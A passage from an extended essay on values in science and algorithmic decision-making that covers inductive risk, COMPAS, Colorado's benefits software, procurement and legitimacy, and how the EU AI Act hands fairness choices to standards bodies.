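Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of live virus in a batch is 1 in 1,000. If the doctor thinks injecting a child with live virus is 10,000 times as bad as withholding a clean dose, the expected harm of injecting is about ten times that of refusing, so the doctor should refuse the batch. If the vet thinks injecting live virus is only 100 times as bad as withholding a clean dose, the expected harm of injecting is about a tenth of that of refusing, so the vet should use the batch. Both can use the same probability, even though they should decide differently. Jeffrey pointed out that the scientist should not simply apply the strictest standard to everyone, because that standard would be wrong for every less demanding use.

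Rudner had anticipated this response. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which itself requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He counted the objection among the weightiest against his own view, and admitted that the view did not match ordinary scientific practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

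Rudner and Jeffrey each have a point. A person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a separate proposition about it, which favours Jeffrey. But other people act on a published number, and whoever publishes it had to stop checking at some point. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but rebuilds his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by widening his assumption about the form in which they have to communicate their results. The form also matters in software. A developer who turns a probability into a score from 1 to 10, and then into "low", "medium" or "high", has decided which differences in risk a judge will notice.

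### Values that enter before the result

Douglas gave a more damaging reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists can be wrong long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method or decide what counts as data. If the final probability depends on those earlier choices, giving it to a public official doesn't let the official make them.

The main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists looked at the same liver slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each of the three readings gave a different tumour count. The seven pathologists in the 1990 group couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted and called any majority of four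 a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

Classing every borderline growth as harmless will understate the danger to the public, while classing them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. The usual remedy is to hide from pathologists which rats received which dose. Any bias in their judgements then applies equally to dosed and undosed animals, so the comparison between them remains valid. Douglas points out that this fails when the borderline cases are concentrated in one group. In the dioxin study, they came mostly from rats on the two higher doses, whose livers also showed other damage that pathologists could recognise.

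The same problem can arise when people label training data. Suppose a developer wants to predict violence, and staff read police reports to decide which past incidents were violent. Two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each. In both, 100 people have a report that is clearly about violence. Another 100 people in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second have an ambiguous report. If staff count ambiguous reports as violent, the base rates are 20% and 12%. If they don't, both are 10%. The instruction for ambiguous reports therefore determines whether the base rates differ, even though staff apply it identically in both neighbourhoods. A court that later receives the model's scores can't tell that anybody made this choice.

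Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that machine learning systems, including tools like COMPAS, contain values much as human decisions do, because their designers have to make tradeoffs, some of which affect groups differently. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, locates one such tradeoff in the training process.

Karaca considers *binary classifiers*, models that sort cases into two classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce its total error on past cases. The modeller can have it treat all errors alike or assign them different penalties in a small table, the *cost matrix*. For example, a bank's model can mistakenly refuse a customer who would have repaid or accept one who won't. A bank that is keen to take risks will set a higher penalty for the first mistake, and a cautious bank for the second.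 Even when trained on the same records, the two banks' models end up with different weights, so each bank's values shape its model before anyone uses it.

Treating all errors alike is still a value judgement. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but useless. Karaca does concede to Jeffrey that measuring how well a finished model fits a given set of test data requires no social values, but choosing the test data and deciding whether the fit is good enough do require them.

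Jeffrey's defenders have a better answer to Karaca than this concession suggests. The bank model in the example outputs only "accept" or "refuse", but a modeller could instead build one that outputs each applicant's probability of repaying and let the bank apply its own costs. That would remove the most obvious value judgement from training, though some would remain. The modeller would still need a *loss function*, the formula used in training to measure how bad each prediction is. Two common choices are squared error and logarithmic loss. If a defendant reoffends, a prediction of 1% risk counts as about four times as bad as a prediction of 50% under squared error, and almost seven times as bad under logarithmic loss. Perfectly accurate probabilities would minimise either loss, but when a model is imperfect, the choice between them helps determine whose risk it gets wrong.

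Johnson goes further and doubts that epistemic virtues are ever free of social values. One example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Its trials had not accounted for average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity, which in practice meant treating men as the standard case.

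The Ambien example doesn't quite establish the larger claim, because the dose was wrong for women by ordinary scientific standards and better science would have caught the error. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) argues that some arguments move too quickly from the premise that data never settle the answer to the conclusion that algorithms must contain values, because the design of learning algorithms also has epistemic justifications. But Sterkenburg accepts the conclusion, because putting those justifications into practice brings in value judgements anyway. Ambien fits this more modest argument well, since testing whether a drug works differently in women takes time and money, and somebody decided, or assumed without deciding, that it wasn't worth it.

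### A developer who ships only scores

Jeffrey's proposal now has a commercial form, in which a developer sells a model that outputs probabilities without setting a threshold, and tells customers that all decisions are theirs. Northpointe came close to this. According to Johnson, its guide for practitioners divides case management into assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation, and the software is only for assessment. There is a good case for keeping the developer out of the later steps, because a judge may use the same score to set bail or to offer help.

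A hypothetical example shows how much the developer still decides when the deployer picks the threshold. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 300 people in each will have the outcome. The developer has detailed records on group A, and the model divides it into 500 people with a 10% risk and 500 with a 50% risk. The developer has much less detailed records on group B, so the model gives everyone in B a score of 30%. The scores are calibrated within both groups.

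| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 40%: wrongly flagged | 250 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
| Threshold of 40%: real cases missed | 50 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Threshold of 20%: wrongly flagged | 250 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Threshold of 20%: real cases missed | 50 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

If a flag means jail, a deployer who lowers the threshold from 40% to 20% jails every harmless member of group B and nobody new from group A. Setting a separate threshold for each group wouldn't help, because the deployer can only flag everyone in B or no one unless it picks people at random. This result comes from the developer's decision about how much to learn about group B, which the deployer can't reverse by adjusting thresholds. No mathematical theorem makes this result unavoidable, since the two groups have the same base rate.

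A conscientious developer could also report how much evidence lies behind each score, so that a judge could tell a 30% based on a long record from a 30% based on little evidence. It could supply separate scores for violent crime and for any new arrest, or train several versions under different labelling rules. Each of these steps leaves a choice to the deployer, which is a good reason to treat Jeffrey's rule as sound advice for any choice that can be passed on. But a developer can't pass on data it never collected, and there would soon be more combinations of scores and versions than any court could compare.

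The deployer also has to be able to use what it receives. Biddle examines *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. When a vendor keeps its methods secret, a judge can't correct for choices made inside the model. Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often widening the disparities in sentences. A developer who knows that many judges will defer to a score can't fairly say the score is only information. Johnson concludes that one could perhaps keep a value-free ideal for the step of updating probabilities on fixed evidence, but that software confined to this step would have implausibly little use.

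### Whose values

Some value judgements therefore stay with the developer, who needs a rule for making them. In Karaca's account, the modeller bases the costs of errors on the *inductive risk profile* of the intended users, meaning how much risk they can bear. In the credit example, the user is the bank, so an applicant who is refused but would have repaid appears in the cost matrix only as lost business. This is a reasonable way to serve a client, and it may well be how most commercial models get their costs, but it gives no independent weight to the interests of the people who bear the errors.

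A second rule is that experts should use their own considered values and disclose them. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, because no one could control judgements made unconsciously. Douglas adds that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes. In *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014), Kevin Elliott and David Resnik argue that scientists who can't keep values out of their advice should be open about them. The "fair enough" standard is close to this rule because it calls for considered decisions and recorded reasons.

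Disclosure works best when the reader can reverse the developer's choice. If a developer writes that it treated a missed case as five times as bad as a false flag, a county that prefers a ratio of two can move the threshold. The county can't change a labelling rule in the same way unless it has the data and can retrain the model. A defendant can do nothing with the information, because he doesn't choose the county's software, whereas a patient who dislikes a doctor's values can sometimes find another doctor. Telling the defendant that the designers cared more about potential victims than about people in his position doesn't give him a reason to accept their view over his own.

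Several philosophers want experts to follow the public's values instead of their own. Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), proposed judging the research agenda by what citizens would choose after learning the relevant facts and hearing each other's needs. Kristen Intemann (2015) argues in *Distinguishing between Legitimate and Illegitimate Values in Climate Modeling* that value judgements in climate models are legitimate if they promote democratically endorsed aims. Andrew Schroeder (2020), in *Values in Science*, distinguishes whether a scientist's value judgement is ethically right from whether it is politically legitimate. Elsewhere, Schroeder argues that scientists should by default work from the values of the public or its representatives, even when the scientists' own values differ.

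The rule is attractive because an engineer has no better claim than anyone else to say how much a wrongful night in jail matters. It also excludes values that almost nobody outside the firm shares, such as a wish to spare the sales department an awkward question. Schroeder has acknowledged that experts may have to contribute to policies they strongly oppose, though people in many jobs accept something similar.

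The rule's requirements are much less clear when the public disagrees about which subgroup should bear a harm. Suppose a town has 7,000 harmless people in one group and 3,000 in another. One design wrongly flags 2% of each group, or 140 and 60 people. A second wrongly flags 1% of the larger group and 3% of the smaller, or 70 and 90 people. The second design harms 40 fewer people in total, but more than half of the people it wrongly flags are in the smaller group.

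If "the public's values" means majority opinion, and people vote for their own safety from error, the larger group will choose the second design. A defender of the rule could exclude bigoted preferences, but wanting fewer mistakes overall isn't bigoted. If the phrase means what citizens would choose after informed discussion, as it does for Kitcher, nobody knows the answer until that discussion takes place, and an expert who has to guess will be tempted to conclude that informed citizens would agree with him. Surveys can show how opinion divides, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers and whether to give more weight to people at risk of being falsely flagged. If it means the values that the public's representatives have written into law, the developer still has to choose between accuracy and equal treatment whenever the law demands both without ranking them. The rule gives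 the clearest guidance where people already agree, but fairness tradeoffs are often hard because people disagree about them.

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath offers a different model in *The Machinery of Government* (2020). Elected politicians can't decide everything, so they leave civil servants a great deal of discretion. Heath argues that civil servants should use it according to principles already at work in the institutions of a liberal state, rather than follow their own conscience or the latest poll. These principles include efficiency, equality and neutrality between citizens' different ideas of a good life. For instance, he defends cost-benefit analysis as a way for officials to count what citizens want without judging whether they ought to want it.

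An official who follows such norms is more predictable than one who follows his conscience, and he doesn't need to know what a divided public thinks. In the town above, though, efficiency is a reason to choose the second design, and equality is a reason to choose the first. Norms of office can rule out favouritism and require the official to treat the next case the same way, but when two norms conflict, he still has to rank them.

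Heath's account applies fairly well to a county official who buys a risk tool, because that person holds an office. A software vendor's engineers hold no such office and have no duty of neutrality towards citizens, and their employer can dismiss them for choosing a fairer design that sells badly. A county could write some of an official's duties into the vendor's contract, for example by requiring the vendor to document its labelling rules and report errors for each group, but someone at the county would first have to know which choices the vendor was making.

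## The view that only public institutions may decide

A contract can oblige a vendor to document its choices, but some lawyers and philosophers object to the vendor making them at all. Their case is strongest when the state uses the system. Under the rule of law, private people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, but officials may do only what it authorises. A jailer, for example, needs a statute to hold somebody overnight. So when legislators haven't said which group should bear more wrongful detentions, the decision doesn't automatically pass to whoever writes the software, and perhaps nobody yet has the authority to make it.

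The objection applies even to careful, unprejudiced vendors. A defendant can appeal a judge's ruling, voters can remove a governor, and an agency that makes a rule has to give reasons that a court can examine. An engineer at Northpointe faces none of these controls. Even if he chose the same balance the public would have chosen, the people in jail would have no way to hold him accountable for it.

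### Programmers who change the rules

Programmers can end up making policy even where the law has already settled it, as the legal scholar Citron found in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that Colorado used to decide who could get public benefits. One rule refused Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Even with newspapers reporting the problem, the state took about two years to fix it.

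Citron treats this as a transfer of lawmaking power that nobody intended. Congress let the states run these programmes, the states hired consultants to turn the rules into code, and the consultants changed the rules in the process. Agency heads answer to an elected governor, but that doesn't give legitimacy to a rule they have never seen. Citron concludes that programmers exceed their legal authority when they make rules, and that they will inevitably keep doing so.

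American courts have tolerated very broad transfers of power to agencies since the 1930s, but some are stricter about transfers to private bodies. Citron cites a 1997 case in which the Texas Supreme Court struck down powers the state had given a private foundation to eradicate the boll weevil, a cotton pest. No state agency could meaningfully review what the foundation did, and the foundation's interests might have conflicted with the public's. Both objections would also apply to a vendor that keeps its model secret and wants to limit its costs.

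An official usually approves the software's answer, but this helps less than one might expect. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but vast numbers were still wrong. Citron blames *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it.

Citron wants vendors to publish their source code. Agencies would test it on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and again whenever the policy changes. Each system would keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind every decision, so that the person affected can challenge it. Officials who hear these challenges would get training about automation bias and would have to explain in detail any reliance on the computer. Citron also suggests review boards where the public could comment on a system's design.

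Most of these remedies are aimed at mistakes. A tester can catch the cancer rule by checking it against the law, but no statute sets the right ratio of wrongful detentions between two groups. Citron's example of Colorado's food stamp software is more useful for gaps in the law. The software asked applicants whether they were beggars. Citron thinks this arguably created a new rule, which should have gone through *notice and comment*, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. The agency would talk to its programmers first, so that the proposal described the rule the computer would actually apply. An agency could publish a risk threshold in the same way, along with the error rates it expected for each group.

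Citron would also keep some decisions out of software altogether, including those where officials must balance conflicting norms that nobody can weigh precisely. Read strictly, this rule would prevent automating pretrial release.

### Policy bought as a product

Agencies usually buy these systems, and Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that the federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from the notice and comment it generally requires for rules. Public purchasing rules mostly protect price, competition and fair bidding. Generally, only a losing bidder can challenge a contract under them, so a person whom the software misjudges usually cannot.

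The Wisconsin case on COMPAS, *State v. Loomis*, shows how public deliberation can be missing when a state uses such a tool. In Broward County, women with a high score reoffended less often than men with the same score, so it matters how the tool uses sex. Wisconsin said that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of his or her own sex. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such tools raised a serious constitutional question. He still advised the Court against taking the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about how the tool should use sex, and conclude that it left the choice to the vendor.

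Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the model was meant to address.

Sometimes the buried choice is about a subgroup that nobody had in mind. In 2002, the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocers from accepting food stamps after its software flagged their sales as signs of fraud. The shops mostly served Muslim immigrants from East Africa. The software flagged patterns such as large purchases a few minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But women often shopped there in groups of two or three, so their purchases came close together. Many customers lacked transport and bought a lot on each trip, sometimes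 an entire goat, and they ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one fraud model for everybody and separate models for different populations is a policy decision. It may also be a fairness tradeoff, since a model that tolerated these patterns would spare honest grocers but might miss a dishonest one who imitated them.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat a purchase as policymaking if the design limits what officials can decide later or settles a question of values. They draw on *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole*, a 1974 case about parole guidelines that closely resembled modern risk tools in how they steered decisions. The Parole Board had adopted the guidelines without notice and comment. The first set listed nine categories of factors for its members to consider, and a later one added a detailed table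 with ranges of months to be served. The Board called these mere statements of policy. The court disagreed, because even the list of factors would draw members' attention to some facts and away from others, and so affect who went free.

Under the proposal, an agency would have to compile a record showing that it understood the main design choices and had reasons for them. If it had no such record, a court could strike down its choices as "arbitrary and capricious", the standard courts already apply to other agency decisions. Since few agencies have the expertise, Mulligan and Bamberger suggest shared teams of government technologists modeled on 18F, a federal office that the government closed in 2025. They also want agencies to publish impact assessments and let people try out prototypes. Residents could, for instance, switch between fairness metrics in a simulation of COMPAS and see the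 consequences of each. Mulligan and Bamberger also call for *contestable design*, in which software shows the officials using it which values it contains and prompts them to question its results.

A court reviewing this record would check whether the agency had reasons, but would not decide which group should bear the errors. An agency could therefore keep the vendor's default and justify it in a respectable memo. But a public official would then have adopted the default, and the people it harmed would know whom to sue or vote against. A more practical weakness is that the federal Act doesn't bind the states and counties that bought COMPAS, which have their own procedural laws.

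### Fairness as a political question

A public body that accepts this responsibility still has to choose between groups with opposed interests. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong argues that researchers mistake this choice for a technical problem when they take a definition of fairness as given and look for the best way to build it into software. Their approach would work if everyone agreed on the definition, but the COMPAS dispute showed that judges and defendants have reason to prefer different metrics. Because any choice of metric favours somebody's interests, Wong appeals to the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or indirectly.

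For a way to decide, Wong turns to health care. Norman Daniels and James Sabin had asked how a health authority or insurer could legitimately refuse to fund some treatments when patients reasonably disagree about priorities. Wong adapts their four conditions to algorithms:

- Publicity: decision makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language which groups the system will affect and how.
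- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they were looking for terms they could all live with.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the choice, and decision makers revise it as evidence and arguments change.
- Regulation: public regulation makes sure that decision makers, including private firms, meet the other three conditions.

Critics have complained that "fair-minded" is too vague. Wong therefore favours a stricter second condition, which requires decision makers to pick the option that is most acceptable to the people who will find it least acceptable. In the earlier example of the town, one design wrongly flags 2% of both groups, and another wrongly flags 1% of the larger group and 3% of the smaller. If people's complaints depend on their risk of a false flag, the highest risk is 2% under the first design and 3% under the second. The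 condition then favours the first design, even though that design wrongly flags 40 more people. But if what matters is the harm to those actually flagged, an innocent person who is jailed loses as much under either design, and the condition doesn't favour either. The stricter condition can therefore lead to a different choice than majority voting would, but only after someone has decided what counts as a complaint.

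A firm could satisfy these conditions under a regulator's supervision, so they don't reserve the choice for the state. Wong even credits Northpointe with publishing its fairness metric and its reasons after ProPublica's criticism, although courts had been using the scores for years by then.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives experts a smaller role. Its main example is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. In cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered the service, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by MIT Technology Review (2016). Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon used race. Amazon said it had started with ZIP codes where many people already belonged to Prime, its paid membership scheme, according to GeekWire.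 Past discrimination helped shape where Black Americans live and what they earn, so a map drawn to minimise cost could easily reproduce that pattern.

Narayanan considers that result unjust but doesn't think scholars can say how much disparity would be acceptable, or how far a retailer must make up for the country's history. Someone could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan thinks people should argue about it through democratic politics, which includes public debate generally as well as elections. Scholars can try to change people's minds, but a criterion that the public rejects will meet fierce resistance however good the philosophy behind it.

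Public decisions may disappoint advocates of stronger fairness rules. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, so a public that decided openly might accept larger disparities than most fairness researchers would. Public debate also doesn't reach every case. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* reported that within about a month of Bloomberg's story, Amazon had announced it would extend same-day delivery to neighbourhoods it had left out. No legislature had voted on the matter, but journalists' maps had embarrassed the company. Such pressure may count as democratic politics in the broad sense, but it does nothing for people whose exclusion no newspaper investigates.

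### Agreeing on a design without agreeing on values

The proposal that lawmakers rank values faces an objection older than AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract, because an official who prefers liberty to safety when little safety is at stake may reverse that preference when the stakes are higher. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, Lindblom wrote that he could describe how he weighed such values only by choosing between particular policies. On his account, officials compare a few concrete options and take their agreement on a policy as the sign that it is good, even if they never agree on its purpose.

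The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later defended something similar under the name of *incompletely theorized agreements*. People can agree to protect an endangered species even if one cares about the animals, another about future medicines and a third about God's creation. If they had to agree on the principle first, they might never protect anything. Lindblom and Sunstein offer a kinder reading of what Bambauer and Zarsky call abdication. Legislators who list accuracy, equality and privacy without ranking them may be sensibly admitting that the ranking depends on the case.

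Designers have to specify and rank a system's goals before any case arrives. Narayanan calls this an Achilles' heel of algorithmic decision-making, because officials have no principled way to set those goals in advance. The most persistent party may then get its way, or the engineers may choose whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks this has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have shifted priority towards the greatest total benefit and away from questions of who deserves an organ, without much public awareness or debate.

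But a program needs only a number, and people can agree on a number for different reasons. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold for detention at a 25% risk of violent crime. One member may vote for it because she thinks releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime is three times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. Another may vote for it because it will fill the existing jail without requiring a new one. The US Sentencing Commission did much the same in the 1980s. Its members disagreed about whether punishment should be based on what offenders deserve or on what prevents crime, but they produced a table of exact ranges in months by relying heavily on data about past sentences.

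So algorithms make Sunstein's option harder to use, though they don't rule it out. Legislators who agree on a threshold decide thousands of cases at once, so they can't leave the next case undecided as judges can. Others can also work out what a threshold implies. If a missed case is k times as bad as a false flag, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + k), so a 25% threshold implies that a missed case is three times as bad. An opponent can say so in a campaign advertisement even if half the legislators were considering only jail capacity.

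If people discover their values by comparing concrete policies, a legislature could ask for several finished designs and vote on them. For Broward County, the options might be the three that Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared: a single threshold, equal false positive rates or equal detention rates, each listed with its estimated effect on violent crime. Legislators could then choose one without having to define fairness. Narayanan similarly suggests that people may have to weigh values while a model is being built and tested, when they can see what each choice does.

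Whoever prepares the options would have a good deal of power, as the vendors did in Bambauer and Zarsky's example of the court with three products. The order of voting matters too. Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Single threshold | Equal false positive rates | Equal detention rates |
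| Bloc 2 | Equal false positive rates | Equal detention rates | Single threshold |
| Bloc 3 | Equal detention rates | Single threshold | Equal false positive rates |

Two of three blocs prefer a single threshold to equal false positive rates, two prefer equal false positive rates to equal detention rates, and two prefer equal detention rates to a single threshold. If members vote on two designs first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. A legislature could reduce these powers by letting police, public defenders and victims' groups each commission a design, and by fixing the voting procedure before anyone sees the numbers.

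An approved design would also go out of date. If arrests or the population change, the same threshold will produce different error rates, so the law would have to set how far those rates may drift before the agency must seek a new vote.

Getting legislators to vote at all is harder, because they have much to lose by naming who will bear the errors. Congress had this problem with military bases, since no member wanted to close one at home. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, which took effect unless the president or Congress rejected the whole list. Members could therefore accept closures without choosing them one by one. A legislature could handle risk tools in the same way, though its members would again be partly avoiding the choice. Unlike the purchase of COMPAS, this process would let the public see the commission's proposal and let elected officials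 reject it.

### Private deployers

If a city dispatched ambulances according to Amazon's delivery map, residents could demand to know what law allowed it, but a retailer doesn't have to justify its deliveries that way. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that American governments often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their decisions, because they hold a monopoly and people can't take their case elsewhere. Companies have no such duty and are often free to decide badly or even at random. In theory, competitors with better methods will drive out companies that decide badly.

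Firms also make distributive choices all the time. A supermarket that opens in one suburb rather than another helps some groups more than others, and so does a bank that closes its branches at four o'clock. Nobody could run a business if a legislature had to approve each of these decisions. The claim that only public institutions may decide is therefore too strong for private deployers. It is more plausible that public institutions should set the limits, as they do with discrimination law, and that firms may choose within them.

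The more power a firm has, the tighter the limits on it should be. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people expect good reasons from an employer or lender, even though they could apply elsewhere, because so much is at stake. Shared software also weakens the argument that applicants can go elsewhere. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff, the chance is 30%. The vendor then has something like the monopoly that justifies stricter duties for governments, even though no single employer does.

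Secrecy also weakens a firm's claim to choose freely, because customers can't go elsewhere over something they don't know about. In December 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon over its delivery service in two mostly Black ZIP codes. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the company had excluded them from its fastest delivery since 2022 while charging about 48,000 Prime members there full price. Amazon replied, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit*, that it always tells customers at checkout when to expect an order and that it had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime in the area.

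The D.C. attorney general sued Amazon under consumer protection law and did not ask a court to decide how evenly a retailer must serve a city. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) quotes him as saying that Amazon "has every right to make operational changes" but may not make them secretly. A public agency that denied two neighbourhoods a service would have to show that the law allowed it to treat them differently, even if it had announced the decision. A developer that sells the same model to a retailer and a parole board may therefore be free to set the default for the retailer but have no authority to set it for the parole board.

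## The European Union's reliance on standards bodies and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, applies to public and private organisations when they use systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or welfare benefits. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the Act's term for the developer that puts a system on the market. EU lawmakers wrote those duties in broad terms and left the detail to others, so several parties can be involved in a fairness tradeoff before anyone settles it.

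Suppose a firm sells software that screens job applicants. Among people who would do the job well, the software rejects 20% of the men and 23% of the women. The firm could close the gap, but employers would then interview more unsuitable candidates. The firm wants to know how large a gap it may leave.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment, or whether a risk that is acceptable on average is still acceptable when it falls mostly on women.

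Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases" that could damage health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate certain biases, as Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias?* The article names no fairness metric, so providers can't tell from it whether to compare selection rates, error rates or predictive value.

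Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions. A tool can be 90% accurate overall while being 95% accurate for nine-tenths of applicants and 45% accurate for the rest. The Act also requires providers to tell buyers, where appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups, but it sets no minimum for any group.

Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* lists the value judgements hidden in phrases like these. The list concerns the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final text kept the key words of all three articles. On Article 9, Veale asks whether the risks that count are risks to individuals or to groups, and who decides which groups. Article 10 refers to "relevant assumptions", and Veale considers making them a political act. A school that uses grades, for example, assumes that they measure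 achievement. On Article 15, Veale notes that only some performance measures penalise a system for doing badly with one group. Veale sees bias as only the most visible of these judgements. The recruitment firm made an earlier one when it decided whether "doing the job well" meant a manager's rating, a sales figure or staying for a year.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) find that the Act distributes such choices among several actors. The choices they consider particularly critical include choosing the concept of fairness, quantifying risks, balancing conflicting values and deciding how much risk is acceptable. They also point out that existing rules on equal treatment are often written for judges, who look at one case after the fact, and are hard to convert into general rules that a firm can apply in advance. This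 helps explain why lawmakers left so much open. Someone still has to rank the competing kinds of fairness, however, and Orwat and colleagues want further political debate so that the choices have democratic legitimacy.

### From the Commission to a committee

The Act's drafters borrowed their method from product safety law, in which legislation states the goal and a *harmonised standard* gives a technical way of reaching it. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) describe the steps in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, the organisation drafts and approves it, and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements. A provider may prove compliance another way, but this is so much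 harder that the standard is nearly compulsory in practice. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

Before the AI Act, nobody had used the method to certify respect for fundamental rights, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that it can't do so. An inspector can test whether a ladder holds a given weight, but whether the recruitment firm's gap amounts to discrimination depends on the job, the reasons for the gap and the alternatives. Gornet and Maxwell think only a court can decide such questions. They would still use standards to spread good practice.

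In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. On data, according to Davis and Schmidt, it requested "procedures for detecting and addressing biases", which again left others to choose the metric and how large a gap to allow. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

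Experts join the committee through a national body, and their institutions pay a membership fee. They come from companies, research institutes and public organisations, or work on their own behalf. The committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed itself in spring 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that most participation in standards work generally comes from large multinational companies that can keep a team of specialists on it. Charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up.

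People outside the committee get their main chance to comment late, when a draft reaches *public enquiry*. Anyone in a member country with a stake in the draft can comment then, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains, but confidentiality rules cover projects while they are under way. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness.

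### A draft that tells providers to choose

The committee's draft on bias, numbered prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, reports that it acknowledges that a system can't do best on every bias metric at once. It then leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who has to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the traits listed in the non-discrimination article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
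- choose a metric for each risk and justify it;
- fix the tolerances, meaning how much error is allowed, before testing;
- record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft is stricter about proof, because a provider has to show that its system is acceptable rather than wait for someone to show that it isn't. Suppose the recruitment firm's figures come from a test on 400 suitable men and 400 suitable women, of whom the software wrongly rejected 80 and 92. Chance alone could easily produce that gap of three percentage points in samples this small, so a critic who had to prove bias would fail. If the firm has to prove that the gap is tolerable, the same uncertainty counts against it. By the usual 95% standard, the true gap could be almost eight points, so the firm would fail if it had set its own tolerance at five. It could pass by testing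 about 2,500 people of each sex and finding the same gap, or by setting its tolerance at ten points for the original test.

Requiring strict proof also makes small subgroups hard to check. A firm may never find 2,500 suitable applicants who are disabled women over 50, so it has a reason to set a generous tolerance for that subgroup or leave it off the list.

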